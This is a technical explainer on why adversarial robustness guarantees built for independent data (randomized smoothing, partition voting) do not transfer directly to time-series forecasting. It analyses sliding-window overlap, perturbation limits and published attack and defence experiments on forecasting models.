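# Why adversarial robustness results for independent data do not carry over directly to time-series forecasting

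## What do robustness results for independent data assume?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps working when someone deliberately alters its data. Most results on it come from tasks such as image classification, where the examples are separate and altering one photograph leaves the others unchanged. In time-series forecasting, which predicts future values of a quantity from its past values, the examples overlap. One hourly reading of electricity demand appears in many of a forecaster's inputs and in many of the targets it learns from, and a forecast may itself become input for the next step. A proof about a single input usually still holds, because it does not depend on other inputs. Problems arise when a guarantee limits the number of examples an attacker can alter, or when a test-set average is used to estimate performance on future data.

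### Attacks and certificates

Most robustness research starts from i.i.d. data, meaning examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and the right answer. A model $f_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ are learned from such pairs, maps $x$ to a prediction. Analysing an attack on the model requires a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change, including a perturbation budget that limits the size of the change. The budget has to apply to some unit of data, and the choice of unit matters much more in forecasting than for images, where the obvious unit is the image.

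An evasion attack changes the inputs of a model that has already finished training. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, write down the form that forecasting research took over from images. For each input $x_n$ the attacker looks for

$$\delta_n^* = \arg\max_{\delta_n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_n + \delta_n),\, y_n\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_n\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

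Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. With $p = \infty$, the most common choice, no entry of the input may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p = 2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\epsilon$. Attackers usually solve the problem approximately by following the gradient of the loss, either in one step that moves every entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss or in many smaller steps. The subscript $n$ means that every input gets its own perturbation and its own $\epsilon$.

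A poisoning attack changes training data so that the victim learns a different model. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, give the usual formula, which nests one optimization inside another:

$$D_p^* = \arg\max_{D_p} \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\big(D_{\text{val}},\, \theta'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}\big(D \cup D_p,\, \theta\big).$$

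In the inner problem, the victim trains on the clean data $D$ and the poisoned data $D_p$ to get parameters $\theta'$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D_p$ to make those parameters perform as badly as possible on clean validation data $D_{\text{val}}$. Poisoning takes more computation than evasion because the attacker must work out how a change in the data shifts the trained parameters. A targeted version replaces $D_{\text{val}}$ with one chosen input and the wrong answer that the attacker wants for it. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Writing the training set as $D \cup D_p$ assumes that poisoned examples are added to the clean ones without changing them.

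NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion and poisoning among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. Researchers have broken many published defences that were supported only by experiments, since a defence that withstands the attacks it was tested on may still fail against stronger ones. This has led to interest in certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated budget can change the output, or lower performance, by more than a stated amount.

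### How one series becomes many examples

A forecaster often has a single record to learn from, $v_1, \dots, v_T$, in which each observation $v_t$ is the value, or vector of values, recorded at one timestamp. Practitioners cut training examples out of this record with a sliding window. In the notation of Su and colleagues, the input holds $L$ consecutive observations, the lookback window, and the target holds the $H$ observations that follow, the horizon:

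$$x_n = (v_n, \dots, v_{n+L-1}), \qquad y_n = (v_{n+L}, \dots, v_{n+L+H-1}).$$

The window then moves forward one timestamp to give the next pair. Each pair spans $L + H$ consecutive observations, so a record of length $T$ yields $N = T - L - H + 1$ pairs.

The value $v_t$ lies in the input $x_n$ when $n \le t \le n + L - 1$, which holds for the $L$ starting points from $t - L + 1$ to $t$. It lies in the target $y_n$ when $n + L \le t \le n + L + H - 1$, which holds for the $H$ starting points from $t - L - H + 1$ to $t - L$. An interior observation, one with $L + H \le t \le T - L - H + 1$, therefore appears in $L$ inputs and $H$ targets. The counts are smaller near the ends of the record, where the first observation, for example, appears in one input and no target.

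A year of hourly readings ($T = 8{,}760$) gives 8,641 training pairs when the lookback window is four days ($L = 96$) and the horizon is one day ($H = 24$). A single interior reading appears in 96 inputs and 24 targets, so altering it changes 120 pairs, about 1.4% of the training set. The per-input attack formula allows up to 96 different perturbations of the same reading, one for each input that contains it. No attacker could write all of them into one historical record, so Su and colleagues require a single "temporally unified" perturbation per timestamp.

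Moving the window 120 steps at a time would avoid the overlap, but it would leave 73 pairs instead of 8,641. Those pairs would still not be independent, because windows that share no observations can still be correlated. Demand in the last hour of one window, for example, resembles demand in the first hour of the next.

### Direct and recursive forecasts

A direct forecaster predicts all $H$ steps from observed values in one go:

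$$(\hat v_{t+1}, \dots, \hat v_{t+H}) = f(v_{t-L+1}, \dots, v_t).$$

A recursive forecaster predicts one step, or one block of steps, and feeds the prediction back as input for the next:

$$\hat v_{t+1} = g(v_{t-L+1}, \dots, v_t), \qquad \hat v_{t+2} = g(v_{t-L+2}, \dots, v_t, \hat v_{t+1}), \qquad \dots$$

With the hourly settings above and one-step recursion, 23 of the 96 input values at the last step are the model's own predictions. Beyond 96 steps, the input would contain no observed values. If an attacker changes a reading $v_t$, the change affects $\hat v_{t+2}$ once in a direct forecast, through $f$, but twice in a recursive forecast, because the input then contains both $v_t$ and $\hat v_{t+1}$, which the change has already shifted.

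Image classifiers have no counterpart to this. The label "cat" does not become part of the next photograph.

### The smoothing guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved what has become the standard certificate against evasion. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to inputs so that the resulting predictor has a provable robustness bound. It starts from any classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise disturbs the input:

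$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $f$ returns the top class on noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g(x + \delta) = g(x)$ for every perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

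and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius comes to about 0.64.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. The defender knows only that $f$ returns class A on at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The attacker shifts the input, and with it all the noisy copies, by $\delta$. Among all classifiers that fit what the defender knows, the probability of class A after the shift is lowest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues show this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the most powerful statistical test. For that worst classifier, the probability is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. It stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the formula for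 $R$ with $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The bound is also tight, because for any larger perturbation the smoothed prediction changes for some classifier consistent with the known probabilities.

This result places no restriction on $f$, which may be a neural network of any size, and assumes no distribution over the inputs. In practice nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to bound its probability from below, and they accept a chance of at most 0.1% that the radius they report is wrong. The noise draws must be independent, and they are regardless of the data, because the defender generates them on a computer.

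Results over a test set are reported as certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of inputs that $g$ classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. On 500 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best smoothed classifiers of 2019 for radii 0.5 and 1.0 reached certified accuracies of 49% and 37%, respectively. Without any attack, the same two classifiers scored 67% and 57%. A radius of 1.0 covers one pixel changed by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels changed by 8 levels each.

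### The partition guarantee

The standard construction against poisoning is a vote among models that share no training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into $k$ disjoint parts, train one classifier on each part, and return the class with the most votes. They assign each example to a part using a hash function, which computes a number from that example alone. An attacker therefore cannot move an example to another part by adding, removing or reordering other examples.

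From this the guarantee follows almost by counting. Adding or removing one training example changes the contents of one part, hence at most one classifier, hence at most one vote. A vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap between them by two. If $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning class $c$ on a test input $x$, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of added and removed examples is at most

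$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ only breaks ties, in favor of the class with the lower index. If 50 classifiers vote 38 to 12 and the winner has the lower index, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same under any 13 insertions or deletions. The guarantee covers only six altered examples, because altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion.

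With $k$ parts, no certificate can exceed $k/2$, so large certificates need many parts, but using many parts leaves each classifier little training data. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Levine and Feizi used 1,200 parts to certify half of the test images against 448 insertions or deletions, at an accuracy of 95.85%. With 3,000 parts, the median certificate rose to 509 and accuracy fell to 93.36%. The small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were much harder: 50 parts gave a median certificate of nine at 70% accuracy, and 250 parts lowered both the certificate and the accuracy.

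*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not affect a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by letting each training example serve several classifiers in a structured way. There may be little room for further improvement, because if an unproved conjecture from *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, a partition vote that uses the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

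### The assumptions, and which guarantee needs which

*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) describes several assumptions behind standard certificates, then replaces those certificates with a bound on average performance over a stream. Six assumptions drawn from this paper and the two original guarantees may not hold in forecasting.

- Each data point belongs to one example. In a series, an interior observation belongs to $L + H$ of them.
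- Each example has its own budget. An attacker on a live series can save effort during quiet hours and spend it just before an important decision.
- Attacks on different examples do not interact. A reading altered to spoil the noon forecast is still in the window at one o'clock.
- Outputs do not return as inputs. In recursive forecasting they do.
- The data distribution is fixed. Demand, prices and weather have seasons and trends.
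- Average performance is an estimate from independent examples. Neighbouring windows are anything but independent.

The smoothing certificate for one input needs almost none of these assumptions. Kumar and colleagues warn that a certificate derived for independent inputs may not hold for correlated ones. That warning is sound for averages over a stream, but stronger than necessary for a single prediction. The theorem compares a fixed $x$ with $x + \delta$, so it applies however $x$ was generated and whatever $x$ shares with other windows, as long as $\delta$ includes every change inside the window. A forecaster can use the theorem unchanged for a yes-or-no question, such as whether demand will exceed capacity tomorrow. The exception is feedback, because at the second step of a recursion the input contains a prediction that the attack has already shifted, so the change in the input is larger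 than the change the attacker made to the observations. One solution is to treat the entire recursion as the function $f$ and add the noise once, to the observed window, since the theorem applies to any $f$.

The partition guarantee does not need i.i.d. data either. It holds for any training set, but it limits the number of changes to training examples, and one reading in a series appears in many examples. Altering one interior reading changes $L + H$ pairs, each of which counts as a removal and an insertion, for a total of up to $2(L + H)$ changes. In the hourly example, one bad reading can count as 240 changes, and the guarantee can never cover more than $k/2$.

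The vote also requires the parts of the training set to stay isolated during training. Levine and Feizi had to correct a training recipe for images that scaled every part with constants computed from the whole training set. Forecasters who scale a series by its overall mean and standard deviation would break the isolation in the same way. The theorem also compares a clean and a poisoned ensemble on the same test input. But the latest readings in a series can serve as training data today and as the lookback window for tomorrow's forecast, so an attacker who alters them changes both the model and its input.

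Results about averages assume far more. Levine and Feizi, like Cohen and colleagues, compute certified accuracy as if the attacker could use the full budget on every test input. A total budget is also easy to handle for evasion attacks on separate inputs, because the attacker must use part of it for each certified prediction they overturn, and these amounts add up. They do not add up in a series, where one sufficiently large change to one reading can overturn as many as $L$ predictions while using only the budget needed to overturn one. They also do not add up for poisoning, even when the test inputs are separate, because all the predictions depend on one training set, and the same few inserted or removed examples can overturn many of them.

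Certified accuracy is usually read as a forecast of future performance, which also requires the test examples to be statistically independent. The 49% figure describes the 500 test images regardless of where they came from. As an estimate for new images, it has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, provided the 500 are independent draws from the distribution that the new images will come from. If they were instead 500 consecutive forecasting windows, and success on one window had a correlation of 0.9 with success on the next, 0.81 with the one after, and so on, the variance of the average would be roughly 19 times as large. The 500 windows would then carry about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the standard error would be close to 10 points. A change in the distribution after the test period would add an error that could not be detected by testing more windows from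 that period.

Some older poisoning guarantees build this dependence into the theorem. Levine and Feizi contrast their result, which applies to each test input, with earlier work that bounds only average accuracy and assumes that test data and clean training data share a distribution. Robust statistics uses a coarser measure, the breakdown point, which is the share of corrupted data beyond which an estimate is no longer informative about the clean data. For a series, that share depends on whether one counts corrupted readings or the windows that contain them.

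## What counts as a small change and a successful attack on a forecast?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the predicted label changes. The perturbation counts as small if a person looking at the picture would not notice it, and a limit of a few brightness levels per pixel roughly ensures that. A forecaster outputs numbers, and almost any change to its input moves them a little, so researchers have to decide how far the forecast must move for an attack to succeed, and what to measure that movement from. Time series also have no standard observer whose perception could define a small change. For example, an engineer may look at demand readings on a chart, an automatic filter may check them for outliers, or the readings may go straight into the model.

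### Limits on readings, time steps and series

The simplest limit comes directly from images: no reading may change by more than $\epsilon$. Researchers usually standardize a series first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ means a tenth of a standard deviation. That sounds tiny, but an attacker who moves all 96 readings in a lookback window by the full amount produces a perturbation with Euclidean length

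$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{96 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.98 .$$

With 100 series in the input instead of one, the $L_2$ length of the change is 9.8 instead of 0.98. The smoothing certificate worked out earlier has a radius of 0.64, so it does not cover even the single-series attack. If all 96 readings in a single series change by the same amount, it covers changes of up to $0.64/\sqrt{96} \approx 0.065$ per reading. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.98 could also change just one reading by almost a full standard deviation, which might well be visible in a plot.

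Su and colleagues use a proportional limit instead, $|p_t| \le \epsilon |v_t|$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$, so each reading may change by up to 10% of its own value. This makes sense for electricity demand, which has a natural zero, but not for temperature. A reading of 20 °C could change by 2 °C, while the same reading written as 68 °F could change by 6.8 °F, or 3.8 °C. A reading of 0 °C could not change at all.

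Other limits restrict which time steps can change. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests large pretrained forecasters and lets the attacker change only a share $r$ of the time steps, each by at most a fixed cap. With $r = 0.25$ and $L = 96$, the attacker can change 24 readings, by default the most recent ones. The paper multiplies the cap by the variance of the input to suit series of different scales, but variance is in squared units, so switching from kilowatts to watts multiplies every reading by a thousand and the cap by a million. Using the standard deviation instead would avoid this mismatch.

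When a forecaster uses many series as input, an attacker may control only a few of them. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits how many series the attacker can change and forbids any change to the series whose forecast is under attack. For example, a trader might move the prices of a few small stocks to distort a model's forecast for a large one.

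### Similarity, frequency and time warping

Limits on how much each reading can change don't account for the shape of the series. Adding 0.1 to one reading and subtracting 0.1 from the next makes the line jagged, while adding 0.1 to both preserves its shape. The two perturbations have the same size under any of the usual norms.

Some attacks therefore try to keep the perturbed series similar to the original. Su and colleagues describe one by Shen and Li that compares three candidates at every step (the current perturbation, the largest upward shift and the largest downward shift) and keeps the one that gives the input the highest cosine similarity to the original. But cosine similarity is a poor measure of the size of a change because it compares only the directions of two vectors. Demand readings of (100, 110, 90) and (120, 130, 110) have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999, although the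 second set is 20% higher on average. An attack could stay within a strict similarity limit and still give the forecasting model inputs that show a jump in demand.

Frequency constraints apply to the Fourier transform, which represents a series as a sum of waves. Slow waves capture trends and daily cycles, and fast ones capture abrupt changes. To avoid adding conspicuous high-frequency noise, an attacker can penalize differences between the spectra of the original and altered series. The attacker weighs this penalty against the damage to the forecast, so it doesn't set a maximum change that a robustness certificate could cover.

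Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a distance that allows for differences in timing. It matches the readings of two series in order, but one reading may match several neighbours in the other series. For series $x$ and $z$ of length $T$, the distance comes from a table. Its entry $D(i,j)$ is the lowest total cost of matching the first $i$ readings of $x$ with the first $j$ readings of $z$:

$$D(i,j) = |x_i - z_j| + \min\big(D(i-1,j-1),\; D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1)\big).$$

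The first entry is $|x_1 - z_1|$, entries outside the table count as infinite, and the last entry, $D(T,T)$, is the DTW distance. The absolute difference can be replaced with another measure of the gap between two readings, such as the squared difference. For example, if $x = (2, 2, 5, 2)$ and $z = (2, 6, 2, 2)$, the peak in $z$ comes one step earlier than the peak in $x$ and is one unit higher.

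| | $z_1 = 2$ | $z_2 = 6$ | $z_3 = 2$ | $z_4 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_3 = 5$ | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| $x_4 = 2$ | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The path with the smallest total difference matches $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $z_1$, the two peaks with each other, and $x_4$ with both $z_3$ and $z_4$. Its total is 1, the difference in height between the peaks. Comparing the series timestamp by timestamp gives $0 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 7$.

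Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that a limit on DTW distance allows every perturbation that the same limit on squared Euclidean distance allows, and others. DTW takes the minimum over all paths, including the diagonal path, which matches readings with the same timestamp and gives the ordinary distance, so the DTW distance cannot be larger. Their attacks target classifiers, for which warping is often harmless. For example, a gesture performed slightly late is still the same gesture. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, make the same case for anomaly detection with an illustration in which a small shift raises the ordinary distance from 0.2 to 1.4 but leaves the DTW distance at 0.2. Researchers can also use DTW to compare attacks. On a set of heartbeat recordings, *TSFool* (2022)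 reports an average distance of 0.64 for its own attack on a classifier and 1.17 for a standard gradient attack.

Forecasting gives less reason to ignore timing. If the evening peak in demand has started to arrive an hour early, tomorrow's peak will probably be early too, and a good forecast should change. Yet the DTW distance for that shift is close to zero. A forecasting model robust to every perturbation within a small DTW distance could not use information needed for a good forecast. Restricting how far the matching can move from the diagonal reduces the problem, but for hourly data even a one-step shift can matter to someone scheduling power plants.

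### How far, and from where?

Let $\hat y$ be the forecast without an attack, $\hat y'$ the forecast under attack, and $y$ the value that later occurs. Most evaluations compare $\hat y'$ with $y$. Su and colleagues, for example, report the percentage by which an attack raises the mean squared or absolute error. This measures the damage to accuracy, but a real attacker does not know $y$ when choosing the perturbation, so an evaluation that gives the attacker $y$ tests the model against a stronger attacker than could exist at that time.

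One alternative is the distance between $\hat y'$ and $\hat y$. Zhang and colleagues use the clean forecast as the reference when they construct attacks because the future is not available. Before any perturbation, the squared distance from the clean forecast is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. A one-step gradient attack would therefore leave the input unchanged, and an iterative attack needs a random first step.

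Movement and error can disagree. Suppose the clean forecast is 100 megawatts and demand turns out to be 110. An attack that moves the forecast to 108 has shifted it by 8 megawatts and cut the error from 10 to 2. An attack that moves it to 120 leaves the absolute error at 10, but the operator now has a surplus where there would have been a shortage. If $e = \hat y - y$ is the original error and $m = \hat y' - \hat y$ is the movement, the squared error changes by

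$$(e + m)^2 - e^2 = m^2 + 2em .$$

The attack helps the forecaster whenever the forecast's movement $m$ has the opposite sign to the original error $e$ and is less than twice its size. Over many forecasts, if the movements are unrelated to the errors, the $2em$ term in the squared error averages out and the mean squared error rises by the average of $m^2$. Small attacks may therefore look harmless, or even useful, on a modest test set. When Su and colleagues adapted existing attacks to apply one perturbation per timestamp, five of them failed to reduce the SegRNN forecaster's accuracy on road-traffic data, and some lowered its mean squared error.

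A targeted attack tries to bring $\hat y'$ close to a sequence the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues build their targets from the clean forecast, as $a\hat y_\tau + c(\tau)$ at each future step $\tau$. A positive $a$ with $c = 0$ rescales the forecast, a negative $a$ flips it, and $a = 1$ with $c(\tau) = b\tau$ adds a steady drift. A target can also shift only selected steps. Such targets suit financially motivated attackers better than maximum error does, since someone selling electricity gains from a forecast that is too high, not from just any error. *INTARG* (2026) also lists steering, systematic bias, overestimation and underestimation among the aims specific to forecasting.

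Zhang and colleagues divide the change in error by the error before the attack, so that targeted and untargeted attacks can be compared on one scale. This ratio can mislead when a model starts out very accurate. An error that rises from 0.01 to 0.03 scores 2, while one that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 scores only 0.8. They therefore also plot the absolute error against the budget. For untargeted attacks, the error in the ratio has to be measured against the values that actually occurred. The clean forecast has zero error against itself, so using it as the reference would make the denominator almost zero.

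Many forecasters predict a probability distribution rather than a single number. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) measure how far an attack moves that distribution using the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. They call a forecaster $\varepsilon$–$\eta$ robust at an input if every change to the input smaller than $\eta$ moves the distribution at each future step by less than $\varepsilon$. The Wasserstein-1 distance can detect attacks that a comparison of means would miss. Suppose an attack changes the forecast from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 5 to one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The distance between the two is about 4 megawatts, and an operator who holds enough capacity to cover the 95th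 percentile would plan for 116 megawatts instead of 108.

The definition treats each future step separately, so an attack could change how the hours depend on one another without being counted. For example, the chance of a whole day of high demand might rise while the distribution for each hour stayed the same. Yoon and colleagues also consider a case that does not arise with images, in which a new and possibly false reading arrives and the forecaster updates its forecast. They measure the size of this change by the distance between the new reading and the model's earlier forecast of it, then compare the forecasts made before and after the reading for the same future dates.

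### Attacking one series through the others

Liu and colleagues show how much error an attacker can cause in the forecast of one series without altering that series. They attacked DeepVAR, a neural network that produces a joint probability forecast for several series, ten in these experiments. On three of their four datasets, the model took in 96 time steps and predicted the next 24. The attacker tried to push one forecast value, usually the last step of the first series, towards either half or twice its clean value. The evaluation used whichever target caused the larger error.

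The attacker minimizes the squared distance between the expected forecast and the target, but may not change any reading by more than $\eta$, alter more than $\kappa$ series, or alter the target series at all. Finding the best $\kappa$ series exactly would take too long, so Liu and colleagues use two approximations. The deterministic attack runs gradient steps on all the series, adds up the absolute changes in each, and keeps the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals. The probabilistic attack learns a distribution from which it draws both the perturbation and the series to alter. It alters at most $\kappa$ series on average, so a single draw may alter more, which makes a direct comparison between the two attacks somewhat unfair.

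The data were hourly occupancy of San Francisco traffic lanes, half-hourly taxi rides in New York, daily views of Wikipedia pages, and hourly electricity use by individual customers. The main measure was weighted quantile loss, where lower is better. It is the error of the predicted quantiles from 10% to 90% against the actual values, divided by the total size of those values.

On the electricity data, the deterministic attack raised the loss by 20%, from 0.285 to 0.341, by altering one other series. Altering five raised it to 0.577, about twice the clean value. The probabilistic attack with $\kappa = 5$ raised it from 0.291 to 0.914. Liu and colleagues also built an attack on the fifth series using a model that forecasts each series separately, and fed the result to DeepVAR. This raised the loss from 0.288 to 0.322, while an attack designed for the joint model raised it to 0.390, so most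 of the damage from the joint-model attack came from exploiting the links between series.

The traffic data provide another case in which an attack improved the forecast. With two target series, the deterministic attack lowered the loss from 0.228 to 0.219 at $\kappa = 1$ and to 0.215 at $\kappa = 3$, but raised it to 0.277 at $\kappa = 5$. The differences at small $\kappa$ may be noise, since this experiment has no error bars.

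These perturbations are not small by the standards of the proportional limit. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to half the largest absolute past value. In a series that peaks at 100 and usually stays near 40, $\eta$ would be 50, so a typical reading could more than double. The attack is sparse and indirect, which may make it hard to trace, but a basic outlier check on the altered series could still catch it.

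They tested three defences. Data augmentation trains the model on noisy inputs. Randomized smoothing does the same and also averages the forecasts over many noisy copies of the input. Mini-max training pits the forecaster against a learned attacker, updating each in turn. The table gives the weighted quantile loss at $\kappa = 9$, when the attacker may alter all the other series, so the attack is no longer sparse.

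| Data and attack | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Augmentation | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, deterministic | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Traffic, deterministic | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, probabilistic | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Taxi, deterministic | 1.21 | 2.56 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.24 |
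| Taxi, probabilistic | 1.21 | 2.48 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| Wikipedia, deterministic | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia, probabilistic | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Mini-max training's advantage is less general than it looks in the table. Against the probabilistic attack on a single electricity series, all three defences did worse than no defence, with losses between 0.49 and 0.59 compared with 0.44. On the Wikipedia data, mini-max training raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.23 when there was no attack. It also increased the error under attack when Liu and colleagues switched to Informer, a Transformer model that predicts single values. At $\kappa = 9$ on the traffic data, the mean squared error was 1.31 without a defence, 0.81 with smoothing and 2.18 with mini-max training.

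Whether mini-max training appears to help even depends on the error measure. In the first row of the table, it lowers the quantile loss from 0.83 to 0.75 but raises the average percentage error from 101% to 125% on the same forecasts. The reported spreads are wide, around 0.4 for both quantile losses, so neither difference is strong evidence.

Liu and colleagues add a certificate for the smoothed forecaster. If $G$ and $G_\delta$ are its cumulative distribution functions before and after the attack, then for $d$ series

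$$\sup_r |G(r) - G_\delta(r)| \le \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\|\delta\|_F ,$$

where $\|\delta\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Two distribution functions can never differ by more than one. With ten series and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound exceeds one as soon as $\|\delta\|_F$ passes about 0.03, and beyond that it guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the defender adds noise of the same size to every reading, whereas the experiments scaled the noise with each reading's value, so the guarantee does not apply to the smoothed models in the table.

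### A targeted attack that uses frequencies

*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for image classifiers. The original attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to change the label. *Fre-CW* replaces that penalty with the mean squared error between the forecast and a target sequence. It also penalizes differences between the frequency spectra of the perturbed and original inputs, and between those of the forecast and the target.

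Feng and colleagues attacked two forecasters, the Transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear, on six standard datasets with a horizon of 96 steps. They set a perturbation limit of 0.25 on normalized data. Their formula applies this limit to the $L_2$ norm of the whole perturbation, but their algorithm clips the change to each reading separately. For a single series with 96 readings, clipping at 0.25 allows an $L_2$ norm of 2.45, almost ten times the limit in the formula.

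The target was the true future plus 10% of its magnitude, and success meant a small mean absolute distance between the forecast and the target. On weather data, PatchTST's distance was 0.216 before the attack, 0.125 after projected gradient descent (a standard iterative attack) and 0.086 after Fre-CW. On electricity data, it was 0.247, 0.185 and 0.154. The frequency term accounts for a small part of the gain, since the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack without it reached 0.093 on weather and 0.164 on electricity. Results for DLinear were similar, and Fre-CW came closest to the target on all six datasets.

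The choice of target makes these numbers hard to interpret. An attacker would need to know the future to construct the target, and the target is so close to the truth that a successful attack may improve the forecast. If the true value is 100, the target is 110 and the clean forecast is 130, moving the forecast to 112 brings it closer to both the target and the truth. This may have happened on ETTh2, one of the electricity-transformer datasets. PatchTST's clean forecast was on average 0.336 from the truth, and the attacked forecast was 0.250 from the target, which is a tenth of the series' average magnitude away from the truth. If that magnitude is below 0.86, the attacked forecast must be more accurate than the clean one, and a standardized series with a bell-shaped distribution has an average magnitude of about 0.80.

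Feng and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on two datasets and reported that Fre-CW beat the standard methods. Their figures support this for ETTh2, where Fre-CW raised the mean absolute error from 0.336 to 0.552 and projected gradient descent raised it to 0.514. On ETTh1, however, Fre-CW raised the error from 0.405 to 0.498, less than the one-step gradient attack (0.517) and projected gradient descent (0.531).

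### Is this only a change of metric?

For a single forecast, the existing theory for image classifiers largely carries over once we change the norm and replace the classification loss with a regression loss. The smoothing theorem covers any set of perturbations whose $L_2$ norm stays below the certified radius, so we only need to work out how large that norm can get under each limit.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest possible $L_2$ norm |
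|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ per reading, $L$ readings | $\epsilon\sqrt{L}$ |
| Share $\epsilon$ of each reading's value | $\epsilon\|x\|_2$ |
| $\epsilon$ per reading, share $r$ of the time steps | $\epsilon\sqrt{rL}$ |
| $\eta$ per reading, $\kappa$ series | $\eta\sqrt{\kappa L}$ |
| $\kappa$ series, no cap on the readings | Unlimited |
| DTW distance | Depends on how much the series varies |

The first four conversions are simple, but they give weaker guarantees for long windows. The theorem can't certify anything if the attack is limited in how many series it changes but not in how much it changes their readings. DTW is hard to convert because shifting a sharp peak in time can produce a large change in $L_2$ norm with no change in DTW distance. The conversion that Liu, Alpcan and colleagues derive for anomaly detectors can return a certified radius of zero. Some distances can be certified directly.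 *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) uses a certificate from work on images, which adds noise to a plan for moving the signal's values around instead of to the values themselves.

The change of loss also costs something. A certificate can limit how far an attack moves the forecast, and then the triangle inequality limits the error:

$$|\hat y' - y| \le |\hat y - y| + |\hat y' - \hat y| .$$

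If the certificate guarantees that an attack moves the forecast by at most 5 megawatts, and the clean forecast turns out to be wrong by 10, the attacked forecast is wrong by at most 15. But nobody knows the clean forecast's error until the actual value is known, so the certificate does not guarantee an accurate forecast in advance. Certified accuracy also has no direct equivalent in forecasting unless the user first decides how large an error still counts as correct.

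The partition guarantee against poisoning is stated in terms of the number of altered training examples, so it doesn't depend on the choice of norm. For forecasts, a median can replace the vote. If an attacker controls three of 51 models, the median stays between the 23rd and 29th of the 51 clean forecasts, ranked by value. How useful this range is depends on how closely the models agree.

Experimental rankings carry over much less well from one error measure or attack goal to another. The same mini-max defence improved one measure of error and worsened another. Fre-CW beat projected gradient descent when the goal was to move the forecast toward a target, but did worse than it on ETTh1 when the goal was to maximise error.

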